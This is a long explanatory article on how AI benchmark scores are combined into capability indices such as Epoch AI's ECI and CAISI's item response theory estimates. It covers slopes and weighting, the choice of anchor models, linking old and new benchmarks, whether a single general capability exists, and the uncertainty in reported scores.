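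Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation. The natural logarithm of the odds is −1.39 at a score of 20% and 1.39 at 80%, a difference of 2.77. Dividing this difference by each benchmark's slope gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

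ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML when their capability is near ARC-AGI's difficulty, but WeirdML separates them better further from that level. Between ECI 165 and 175, for example, the expected score rises from 98.4% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI and from 83% to 91% on WeirdML.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores alone can't determine where zero falls on Epoch's scale or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them the same. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, so someone has to fix two values by convention.

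Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now fits the model on a raw scale where the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one. It then converts each capability so that its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, get 130 and 150:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

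In the older results, Ho and colleagues estimated the original GPT-4 at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If that version of Sonnet is the anchor, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 125. Epoch now puts it at about 126, although both the benchmarks and the fitting method have changed.

The choice of anchors is harmless, but new data about the anchors can change other models' scores. If new results increased the estimated raw gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%, the formula would still fix that gap at 20 points. A ten-point gap between two other models would then shrink to about nine, even if their raw capabilities hadn't changed.

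CAISI's model gives every task the same slope, so CAISI needs to fix only the zero of its scale. One CAISI point therefore corresponds to the same change in odds on every task. With ECI, the change varies by benchmark. A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used least squares. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large parameter values. The calculation took a few seconds at most and gave one best value for each parameter. The method treated a five-point error the same on every benchmark and at every level of performance.

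Epoch AI's current method lets the expected size of errors vary. It treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, which is suited to numbers between 0 and 1. If μ is the predicted score, the standard deviation is

$$2 \sigma_b \sqrt{\mu (1 - \mu)}$$

where σ with the subscript b is the noise level of the benchmark, not the logistic function. With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is ten percentage points at a predicted score of 50% but only about four at 95%. A five-point shortfall is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range and more surprising near the top. Epoch estimates the noise separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence on the result.

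The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, called a prior, and updates it using the scores. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they favour no particular value. The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical. In effect, the method estimates typical slopes from all the benchmarks, and gives a benchmark with only a few scores a slope close to those. The result is a distribution for each model's capability, and Epoch publishes its mean with a credible interval.

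Epoch notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the fit. For instance, if a handful of similar models all do badly on a benchmark, the benchmark may be extremely hard with a shallow slope or moderately hard with a steep one. With its usual setup, PyMC, the software Epoch uses, would need about 12,000 draws in each of several runs to explore these combinations. Epoch uses fewer draws by first running a short pilot to learn how the parameters are correlated, which saves time without changing the results.

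### How estimated slopes become weights

The same derivation shows what happens when tasks have different slopes. Each term in the log-likelihood now changes at the rate α(y − p) as capability rises, so at the maximum

$$\sum_j \alpha_j y_j = \sum_j \alpha_j p_j(\theta)$$

With complete data, models rank in order of their total score, with each task weighted by its slope. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different capability estimates because they failed different tasks.

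Nobody sets these weights by hand, but they still depend on the suite. For one task j, setting the derivatives for difficulty and slope to zero and combining them gives a sum over all models i:

$$\sum_i \theta_i y_{ij} = \sum_i \theta_i p_{ij}$$

The left side is large when the capable models solve the task and the weak ones fail it. The predicted probabilities can match that pattern only if the slope is steep. If success on the task is unrelated to capability, the best slope is zero and the task gets no weight. Since capabilities are estimated from results on the whole suite, tasks whose results agree with the overall ordering of the models get more weight.

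The ECI works similarly, except that noise also matters. When scores are close to their predicted values and the noise is small, a benchmark's influence is roughly proportional to its slope divided by the square of its noise level. Suppose an aggregate contains only WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and both are equally noisy. The scores of the two models below are invented.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
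| ARC-AGI | 72% | 60% |
| WeirdML | 39% | 60% |
| Plain average | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| Average weighted by slope | 62.9% | 60.0% |
| Approximate ECI | 148.5 | 147.7 |

Q's plain average is 4.5 points higher, but P has the higher ECI. P's ARC-AGI score alone suggests an ECI of about 150, while its WeirdML score alone suggests about 140. The combined estimate is much closer to 150 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

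This is reasonable if WeirdML is a less precise measure of the same capability, but harder to justify if it measures a separate, valuable skill. In a suite full of mathematics and coding benchmarks, a good negotiation test that ranked the models differently would get a shallow slope and have little weight in the estimate. Adding more mathematics benchmarks would strengthen this effect, in addition to causing the double counting that occurs in an ordinary average.

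Psychometricians have long disagreed about how to handle tasks with different slopes. As Truong and Koyejo describe it, followers of Georg Rasch think a test with unequal slopes doesn't measure just one thing, so they would remove the tasks that don't fit. Others keep those tasks and estimate their slopes, because real data never fit perfectly. CAISI chose the one-parameter model for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance". These are practical reasons and don't show that CAISI's tasks have equal slopes.

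The choice may make little difference to rankings within a single benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted a model with estimated slopes to several safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with rankings by plain score. The rank correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. Different benchmarks are usually less alike than questions within one benchmark, so slopes may matter more in the ECI.

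The estimated distances between models are less reliable, especially near the maximum score. On one of the safety benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this as a finer ranking of the safest models, but at that level a few failures can change an estimate substantially. A model with a perfect record has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a higher capability always makes the record more probable. Only a prior or a penalty can keep the estimate finite, so the distances at the top depend partly on how strong the prior or penalty is.

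### Comparing models that took different tests

The main advantage of IRT over an average is that it can compare models that took different tests. In the one-parameter model, the ratio of two models' odds on the same task is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_A - \delta}}{e^{\theta_B - \delta}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

The difficulty cancels out of the ratio, so any task should give the same comparison between A and B. If tasks have different slopes, the ratio also depends on the slope, which the fit has to estimate well.

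Suppose B is the only link between A and C, and all the tasks within each benchmark are equally difficult.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | – |
| Model B | 50% | 20% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A is better than B by a factor of four. On the hard benchmark, C's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, so C is also better than B by a factor of four. A and C are therefore equally capable, although A's only score is 30 points higher than C's.

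Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested this on simulated data, where the true ranking is known. One simulation had eight security products and six types of attack, with a third of the results missing. A weak product had faced only easy attacks, and a strong one mostly hard attacks. The plain average ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth. Its ranking correlated at 0.81 with the true one, whereas IRT recovered the true ranking exactly. In a simulation of 12 language models on eight tasks with no missing data, both methods recovered the true ranking exactly.

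In another 150 combinations of missing data and differences in difficulty, IRT's average correlation with the truth never fell below 0.993. But Kang generated the results from the same IRT model that the method then fitted. The simulations show that IRT corrects for easy and hard tests when its assumptions are true and at least three systems are tested on each item. Kang doesn't claim that real AI models follow those assumptions, and the simulations can't show it.

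### Few models and many questions

Psychologists developed IRT for exam results, where thousands of students may answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions but only a few dozen models, many of them from the same few developers.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much these differences matter. They took question characteristics and capability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, then simulated results under three IRT models, so that they knew the correct answers. In 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four ways of fitting the data:

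- Marginal maximum likelihood is a standard method for human exams. It usually assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters. Epoch uses a method of this kind.
- Variational inference is a faster approximation.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator uses neural networks to infer the models' abilities and the questions' characteristics.

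The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could produce unreliable model rankings and estimates of question characteristics when there were few models or when the models' capabilities weren't normally distributed.

Task difficulties are hard to estimate precisely from only a few models. CAISI used 35, and each result is most informative about a task's difficulty when the model has an even chance of solving it. If the models' capabilities were known exactly, the standard error of a task's difficulty would be about 59 points on CAISI's scale if all 35 had an even chance of solving it, and about 135 points if each had a 95% chance. Estimates are less precise when the models have similar capabilities, because tasks far from their level are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Similar capabilities also make a task's slope hard to estimate,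 since the slope depends on how results differ between stronger and weaker models.

Errors in the difficulty of single tasks partly average out when a model's capability depends on hundreds of them. They matter more to someone who wants to judge the tasks themselves. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator and used it to examine 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions. It fits four parameters per question:

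$$p = c + (d - c)\, \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here a is the slope and b the difficulty. The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, and the ceiling d is the chance for a very strong one, which can be below 1 if the question is faulty. The guessing rate and ceiling are useful additions, but with them the method has to estimate about 167,000 question parameters. Zhou and colleagues concluded that popular benchmarks were too easy, partly saturated and probably contaminated. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a later extension of the method, says that they tested the accuracy of its single best estimates but not how uncertain those estimates were.

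The warnings from Jiang and colleagues apply less directly to the ECI, which has 264 published models and only 59 benchmarks. Epoch uses benchmark averages, so it doesn't need to estimate anything about single questions, and its flat prior doesn't assume that capabilities are normally distributed. But many of its benchmarks still have few scores. CAISI has a more difficult combination of few models and many tasks, but it avoids estimating slopes. Its rankings are probably more reliable than its estimated distances between models, because with nearly complete data the order depends mostly on weighted totals.

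### Estimating how hard questions are

Sun and colleagues think a small number of models can be enough to estimate difficulty if evaluators choose them carefully. They fitted the one-parameter model to 25 benchmarks in seven domains. For non-agentic benchmarks, they chose 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters from different levels of a public ranking, and ran each model up to 32 times per question. For agentic benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. Every benchmark passed their seven checks on the data and the fit. The difficulty estimates remained stable when they left out any one of the 12 models.

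This is compatible with the findings of Jiang and colleagues, because the AI models' capabilities vary widely and the item response model has no slopes to estimate. Repeated runs also reduce the noise in each success rate, but they can't remove the quirks of a particular AI model. Leaving out one AI model at a time doesn't show what would happen with a completely different set of 12.

A benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions is another hidden weight, because models can differ more at one level of difficulty than at another. Suppose two models both solve 95% of easy questions, but one solves 20% of hard questions and the other 50%. They would score 80% and 86% on a benchmark with 80% easy questions, but 35% and 59% on one with 80% hard questions. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a noticeably uneven mix. Spreading their questions evenly from easiest to hardest would require moving them by an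 average of at least 10% of the full difficulty range.

Sun and colleagues default to an even spread of question difficulties when nobody knows which difficulties matter most, but they don't claim that it is always best. A benchmark for choosing a customer-service model, for example, may need mostly easy questions.

A benchmark can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty that contain no questions. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range narrower than the largest gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. They used an algorithm to rewrite existing questions at the missing difficulty levels. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21–39%.

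### Linking old and new benchmarks

Comparisons over several years need models that have taken both older and newer tests, as B did in the example of A, B and C. If B had scored 10% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, its odds would have been 1 to 9, and C's odds of success would have been 9/4 times A's. On CAISI's scale, that ten-point change in one percentage score would move C from level with A to about 140 points ahead.

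More links make such errors less serious, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. With no links, the identifiability problem would return, because adding 100 points to every new model and new benchmark would not change any predicted score. If slopes varied, stretching the new part of the scale relative to the old would not change the predictions either. A few weak links rule this out in principle, but a wide range of shifts and stretches would still fit the data almost equally well.

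CAISI includes older benchmarks in its fit to link new results to earlier ones. The GLM-5.2 report lists six of them, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, although they no longer appear in its table of scores.

Newer benchmarks often provide weak links because almost every model does badly on them. Suppose several models with an ECI of 150 all score about 2% on a new benchmark. Its difficulty is about 169 if its slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, but about 199 if its slope is as shallow as WeirdML's. This 30-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the scores aren't enough to determine which value is right. If the next model then scores 30%, the steep curve implies a gain of about 15 ECI points and the shallow one a gain of 38. Other benchmarks would normally help determine which estimate is right, but many of the older ones may be saturated by then.

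In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to prevent poorly measured new benchmarks from distorting the capability scale. Zhu first fitted the model to ten linking benchmarks that still distinguished between newer models, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. Zhu then held those benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating all the other parameters, using a total of 4,605 scores for 782 models.

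With this method, any fault in the linking benchmarks affects the whole scale. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on these benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Zhu could test nine of the ten linking benchmarks for signs that they worked differently for older and newer models, and six of the nine showed a pattern consistent with contamination.

Removing those six hardly affected the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, but it did change the distances between models. Zhu used the scale to estimate how quickly the price of a given level of capability had fallen. The capability estimates implied a fall of about 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and about 32% without the six. In Zhu's main analysis, which allowed for uncertainty in the capability estimates, removing the six reduced the estimated fall from 40% to 29% a year, a difference that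 could be due to chance.

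## Whether one number is enough

The methods behind the ECI and CAISI's estimates give each AI model a single capability value, and its expected score on every benchmark rises with that value. A model with a higher value should therefore score higher than other models on every benchmark, apart from noise. Actual results often don't fit this expectation. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on abstract puzzles but 5 points ahead on one of the mathematics tests. If such exceptions are random, one number per model loses little information, but if they follow a pattern, it leaves out real differences in what the models do well.

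### How closely benchmarks agree

A simple check is whether models rank in the same order on different benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated it for a group of benchmarks, every pair of which shared at least five models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. (Epoch's method notes reverse those two figures, but its conclusion that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them fits only this order.) If skills at mathematics and coding were unrelated, the median for different kinds would be near zero.

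Some of these correlations are very rough. With five models, reversing the order of the top three lowers a perfect correlation to 0.6.

Each benchmark also correlates with the ECI, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the ECI is calculated from the same benchmarks.

### Principal components

Correlations compare two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis (PCA) finds patterns across the whole table. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

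If n benchmarks vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variation is

$$\frac{1 + (n - 1)r}{n}$$

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, that is only 8%. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, it is 81%.

Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, goes a step further and proposes a cause. With one factor, it splits model i's score on benchmark j into two parts:

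$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + u_{ij}$$

Here f is the model's value on the shared factor, λ (lambda) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and u is everything specific to the benchmark, including noise. If the scores are standardised, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their λ values, so values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Item response theory with one ability works in much the same way but uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

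Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the ECI, which then had 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly even, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath's Tier 4. So a model with a high value on this component tends to score well on all the benchmarks.

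The next component was much smaller. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
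| VPCT | Simple physics in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". A high value means that a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level, not that it is better overall.

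Epoch AI doesn't say how much of the variation Claudiness explains. It compared the components with those in random data of the same shape, and Claudiness was only borderline significant. The smaller components looked like noise.

How Epoch filled empty cells may also have affected the result. It estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results, which tends to make a table look more orderly than it is. This could strengthen the general component, and if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, it could also make Claude models look more alike.

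A share of "about half" is also well below the 81% implied by Zhu's correlations. By the formula above, it corresponds to an average correlation just under 0.5 in a table of 20 or 30 benchmarks. The size of the general component evidently depends a good deal on which models and tests the table includes.

### What the one-number fit gets wrong

Another check is to fit one capability per model and look at the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71, which rose to 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The fit is good, but R² measures errors relative to the spread of scores, which is wide here because the models range from very weak to very strong. If the scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.71 would still leave a typical error of about 13 points. That error is unimportant when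 comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it is larger than most gaps between the leading models in any given month.

The prediction errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench also differ by developer. Some Claude models did better than predicted in coding or worse with images, and some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. The pattern is at least hard to explain as pure noise, since random errors would not tend to differ by developer.

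According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than expected from their general ECI. But the weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI. So a developer's profile can change within a year or two, which makes it harder to correct for.

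### Separate scores for software and mathematics

Epoch now publishes a SWE-ECI for software engineering and a Math-ECI alongside the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in one domain. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in that domain. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160, it does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

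The order of two leading models can depend on which index a reader looks at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values from September 2026:

| | General ECI | Math-ECI | SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 (a record) | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

If these small gaps are reliable, someone who used the general index to choose a model for writing software would choose the wrong one. The general index values have since changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in late October, still behind Astra, which shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5.

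The domain indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software, a limitation Epoch warns about. Suppose the best models go from 140 to 150 on the general ECI in a year, while their scores on a mathematics benchmark go from 20% to 80%. The general fit gives that benchmark a difficulty of 145 and a steep slope, and converting the two scores back to the ECI scale gives 140 and 150. If the scores had gone only from 40% to 60%, the fit would have given the benchmark a shallower slope, and the conversion would again give 140 and 150. The indices can still reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a company whose models move from below their general level to above it.

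An index of general capability can leave out a domain that governments care about a great deal. Epoch's general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so measuring cyber skills needed a different procedure. Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the whole model before calculating a Cyber ECI.

Artificial Analysis also has domain indices, and one of their results supports using a single number. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led all eight in July 2026, including finance, law, medicine and engineering, although the order of the models below the top group varied by industry. But the tests for different industries may have a lot in common. Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index*, for example, includes general science, reasoning, coding and office work as well as engineering knowledge. If the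 other indices draw on the same general skills, a model that is good at those would do well in them too.

### Where humans break the scale

The one-number assumption fails much more clearly when people take the tests. The average person scores about 60% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while V4 Pro scored 46%. But V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, where highly educated people working outside their own field score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A single scale would have to put people above V4 Pro to fit the first result and below it to fit the second.

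This is why the independent team that rebuilt the ECI with human baselines left eight benchmarks out of its one-number version. Its baselines covered nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. In a second version, the team kept all the benchmarks and scored each test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

The method is multidimensional item response theory, which Jo and Wilson describe as the same kind of model with a list of abilities in place of a single one. In the four-ability version, the expected score is

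$$g + (1 - g)\,\sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)$$

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The function σ is the usual S-shaped curve.

The team named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

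- **Fluid intelligence**: ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning**: GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry.
- **Agentic capabilities**: long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- **Legacy QA**: older question-answering tests.

The best AI models score higher than every human group on scientific knowledge, but lower than every group except average humans on fluid intelligence. The human lead on legacy QA means little without results from recent models.

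To compare versions, the team predicted each score from the others and summed the log probabilities the model gave to the actual scores. The version with four abilities scored about 1,000 higher on this measure than the version with one, with a standard error of 33. The version with three abilities achieved roughly four-fifths of that gain. These improvements are large, but the data included people and the tests that people find easy, and a single scale can't fit those results, so the comparison doesn't show how much four abilities would help with AI models alone.

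It is also unclear whether these four abilities are the right ones. The table is very sparse, and the average test-taker has only about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of abilities that explained the data about equally well. The runs settled on one set only after the team assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic capabilities.

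The equation also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This isn't always realistic, since geographical knowledge doesn't help a model on GeoBench if it can't make out the picture. Jo and Wilson describe models from education research that treat each skill as mastered or not, and can require every relevant skill for a correct answer. To solve 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, a pupil needs both addition and subtraction. The team tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the fit didn't converge. That may be because the table has so little data, rather than because AI models don't work this way.

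### The case for a real general capability

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on every ability.

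The best evidence for the deep world comes from the history of language models. Early on, training models to predict the next word in ordinary web text was enough to beat specialised systems at one language task after another, without separate work for each task. This is stronger evidence than any correlation because a single change in training preceded improvements on many tasks.

The pooled number also predicts METR's time horizons, a measure from outside the suite of how long a task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 for the pooled estimate, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks did better than the pooled estimate, but none of them had more than 13 data points. If benchmark scores reflected only unrelated skills, it would be surprising for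 their common part to predict time horizons better than most of the benchmarks do.

A general capability can be real even if other things, such as Claudiness, also matter. In the same way, a person's overall fitness affects both running and swimming, although some people are better at one than the other.

### Other explanations

The choice of models can by itself create much of the agreement between benchmarks. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among children of the same age. Similarly, the models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any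 task. On a benchmark such as Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, some models may well rank differently than on other tests.

A rough calculation suggests that release date explains only part of the correlation between benchmark scores. In Zhu's data, date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. If date affects scores only through that factor, removing its influence would lower the average correlation from 0.79 to about 0.65. Among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark would still tend to do well on others. But these models also differ in size and in how much their developers spent, so the remaining correlation need not reflect a single ability either.

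A model may also do well in many fields because its developer worked on each one separately. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. A company with more money and computing power can do more of this in every field, so its models would lead in every field even if practice in one didn't help with any other. Claudiness is some evidence for this view, since Anthropic put a lot of effort into agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak, partly because specialised training may also help with other tasks.

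Similar tests can also produce a common factor. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark depends equally on a random 60 of them. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6 even though no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this kind of objection to Spearman's general factor in 1916. The objection is fairly strong for AI suites, which contain a lot of mathematics, coding and written reasoning. Shared question formats might also contribute to a common factor, since Jo and Wilson note that AI models' errors depend systematically on how a question is phrased and set up. A model that handles multiple-choice questions badly would lose points on every test that uses them.

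### The comparison with human intelligence

Epoch's comparison of the ECI with an IQ test is statistically reasonable. But after a century of argument about Spearman's factor, researchers still haven't settled what causes the positive correlations between people's test scores, so finding similar correlations in AI models isn't enough to establish their cause.

An IQ score compares a person with others of about the same age, while the ECI compares models released years apart. A developer can also use last year's results to train the next model on whatever went badly, which is much harder to do with a person. The human baselines show that a factor estimated from AI models doesn't describe people well. A high score on graduate science questions is a good sign of general capability in an AI model, but in a person it mostly shows what they studied.

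The factor doesn't describe all AI systems either. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low ECI values despite being very capable in their own field. The strong general component is therefore a finding about general-purpose language models. Adding a few hundred specialised systems to the table would probably weaken that component.

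### What would tell the explanations apart

One useful test would be to give existing models a new benchmark on an unusual task, with questions none of them had seen. A model's general capability should predict its score if the deep view is right, but much less so if the contingent view is right, because nobody had prepared the models for the task. Epoch AI suggests this test but didn't run it. It notes that outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for those models. It also notes that well-known benchmarks aren't a fair sample, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention.

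Researchers could also compare models released within a few months of each other and trained with similar computing power. If scores on different kinds of task were still highly correlated, differences in age and computing power could not explain the correlations. The independent team made a bigger change to the group of test-takers by adding people, and a single scale no longer fit the results. This shows that people and AI models have different profiles of ability, but not why AI models resemble one another.

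The most direct evidence would come from training experiments. A developer could make several copies of one model, train each on a different kind of task with the same amount of computing power, and test every copy on all the tasks. If training on coding raised scores in law and biology nearly as much as training on those subjects did, that would be strong evidence for the deep view. If each copy improved mainly at its own subject, the general component would be due more to developers' budgets and priorities. None of the studies above controls training in this way, because they all use finished models whose developers had already decided what to work on.

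## Reporting the uncertainty

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI. How much a gap like that means depends on how uncertain each value is. An aggregate can be off for at least six reasons:

1. **Runs.** A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.
2. **Questions.** A different set of equally suitable questions would have given a different score.
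3. **Fitted parameters.** A latent capability depends on difficulties, and sometimes slopes, that are estimates themselves.
4. **Test conditions.** Testers choose the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the rules for grading.
5. **Method.** Another way of averaging or fitting the same scores would give different values.
6. **Suite.** So would another reasonable choice of benchmarks.

Statisticians have standard formulas for the uncertainty from runs, questions and fitted parameters. People also have to choose the test conditions, methods and benchmark suites, and published intervals mostly leave out the uncertainty from those choices.

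### Runs and questions

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one that unlimited testing would give. If a model attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 81% on the 489 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which matches CAISI's figure. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, in this case from 77.5% to 84.5%. If a tester repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

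Repeating each task helps only up to a point. With k attempts per task,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

V is how much the chance of success varies between tasks, and W is how much results vary between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the uncertainty that comes from W. If a model always solves 60% of the tasks and always fails the other 40%, W is zero, and running each task a thousand times gives no more precise an estimate than running it once.

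Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and reported a score of 0.55 ± 0.03, where 0.03 is one standard error. The benchmark has about 200 questions, so the model made about 3,200 attempts. If all the attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.009. The reported 0.03 is much closer to the standard error for 200 questions attempted once each.

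CAISI seems to treat repeated attempts at the same question as independent. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics benchmark with 30 questions, it reports a score of 97.1 ± 1.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI doesn't state the number of attempts, but the scores and standard errors in that row fit 210, or seven per question, which would mean V4 Pro failed six times. If it failed once on each of six questions, a standard error that allows for the small number of questions would be about 1.1 points. If all six failures were on one question, that standard error would be 2.9 points, more than twice the published figure.

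A test with few questions can add substantial uncertainty to a whole aggregate. For its index, Artificial Analysis runs each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science three times, and GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points if the three attempts at a task are independent and 5.8 if they always have the same result. Because the test has 15% of the weight, it alone adds an uncertainty of ±1.0 to ±1.7 points at the 95% level to Astra's index score, which is one point behind that of Claude Opus 5.5.

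Shrinking benchmarks to save money increases the uncertainty. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested very small subsets of existing benchmarks. In many scenarios, these subsets ranked models less consistently than the full benchmarks. Selecting the questions carefully often worked no better than picking them at random.

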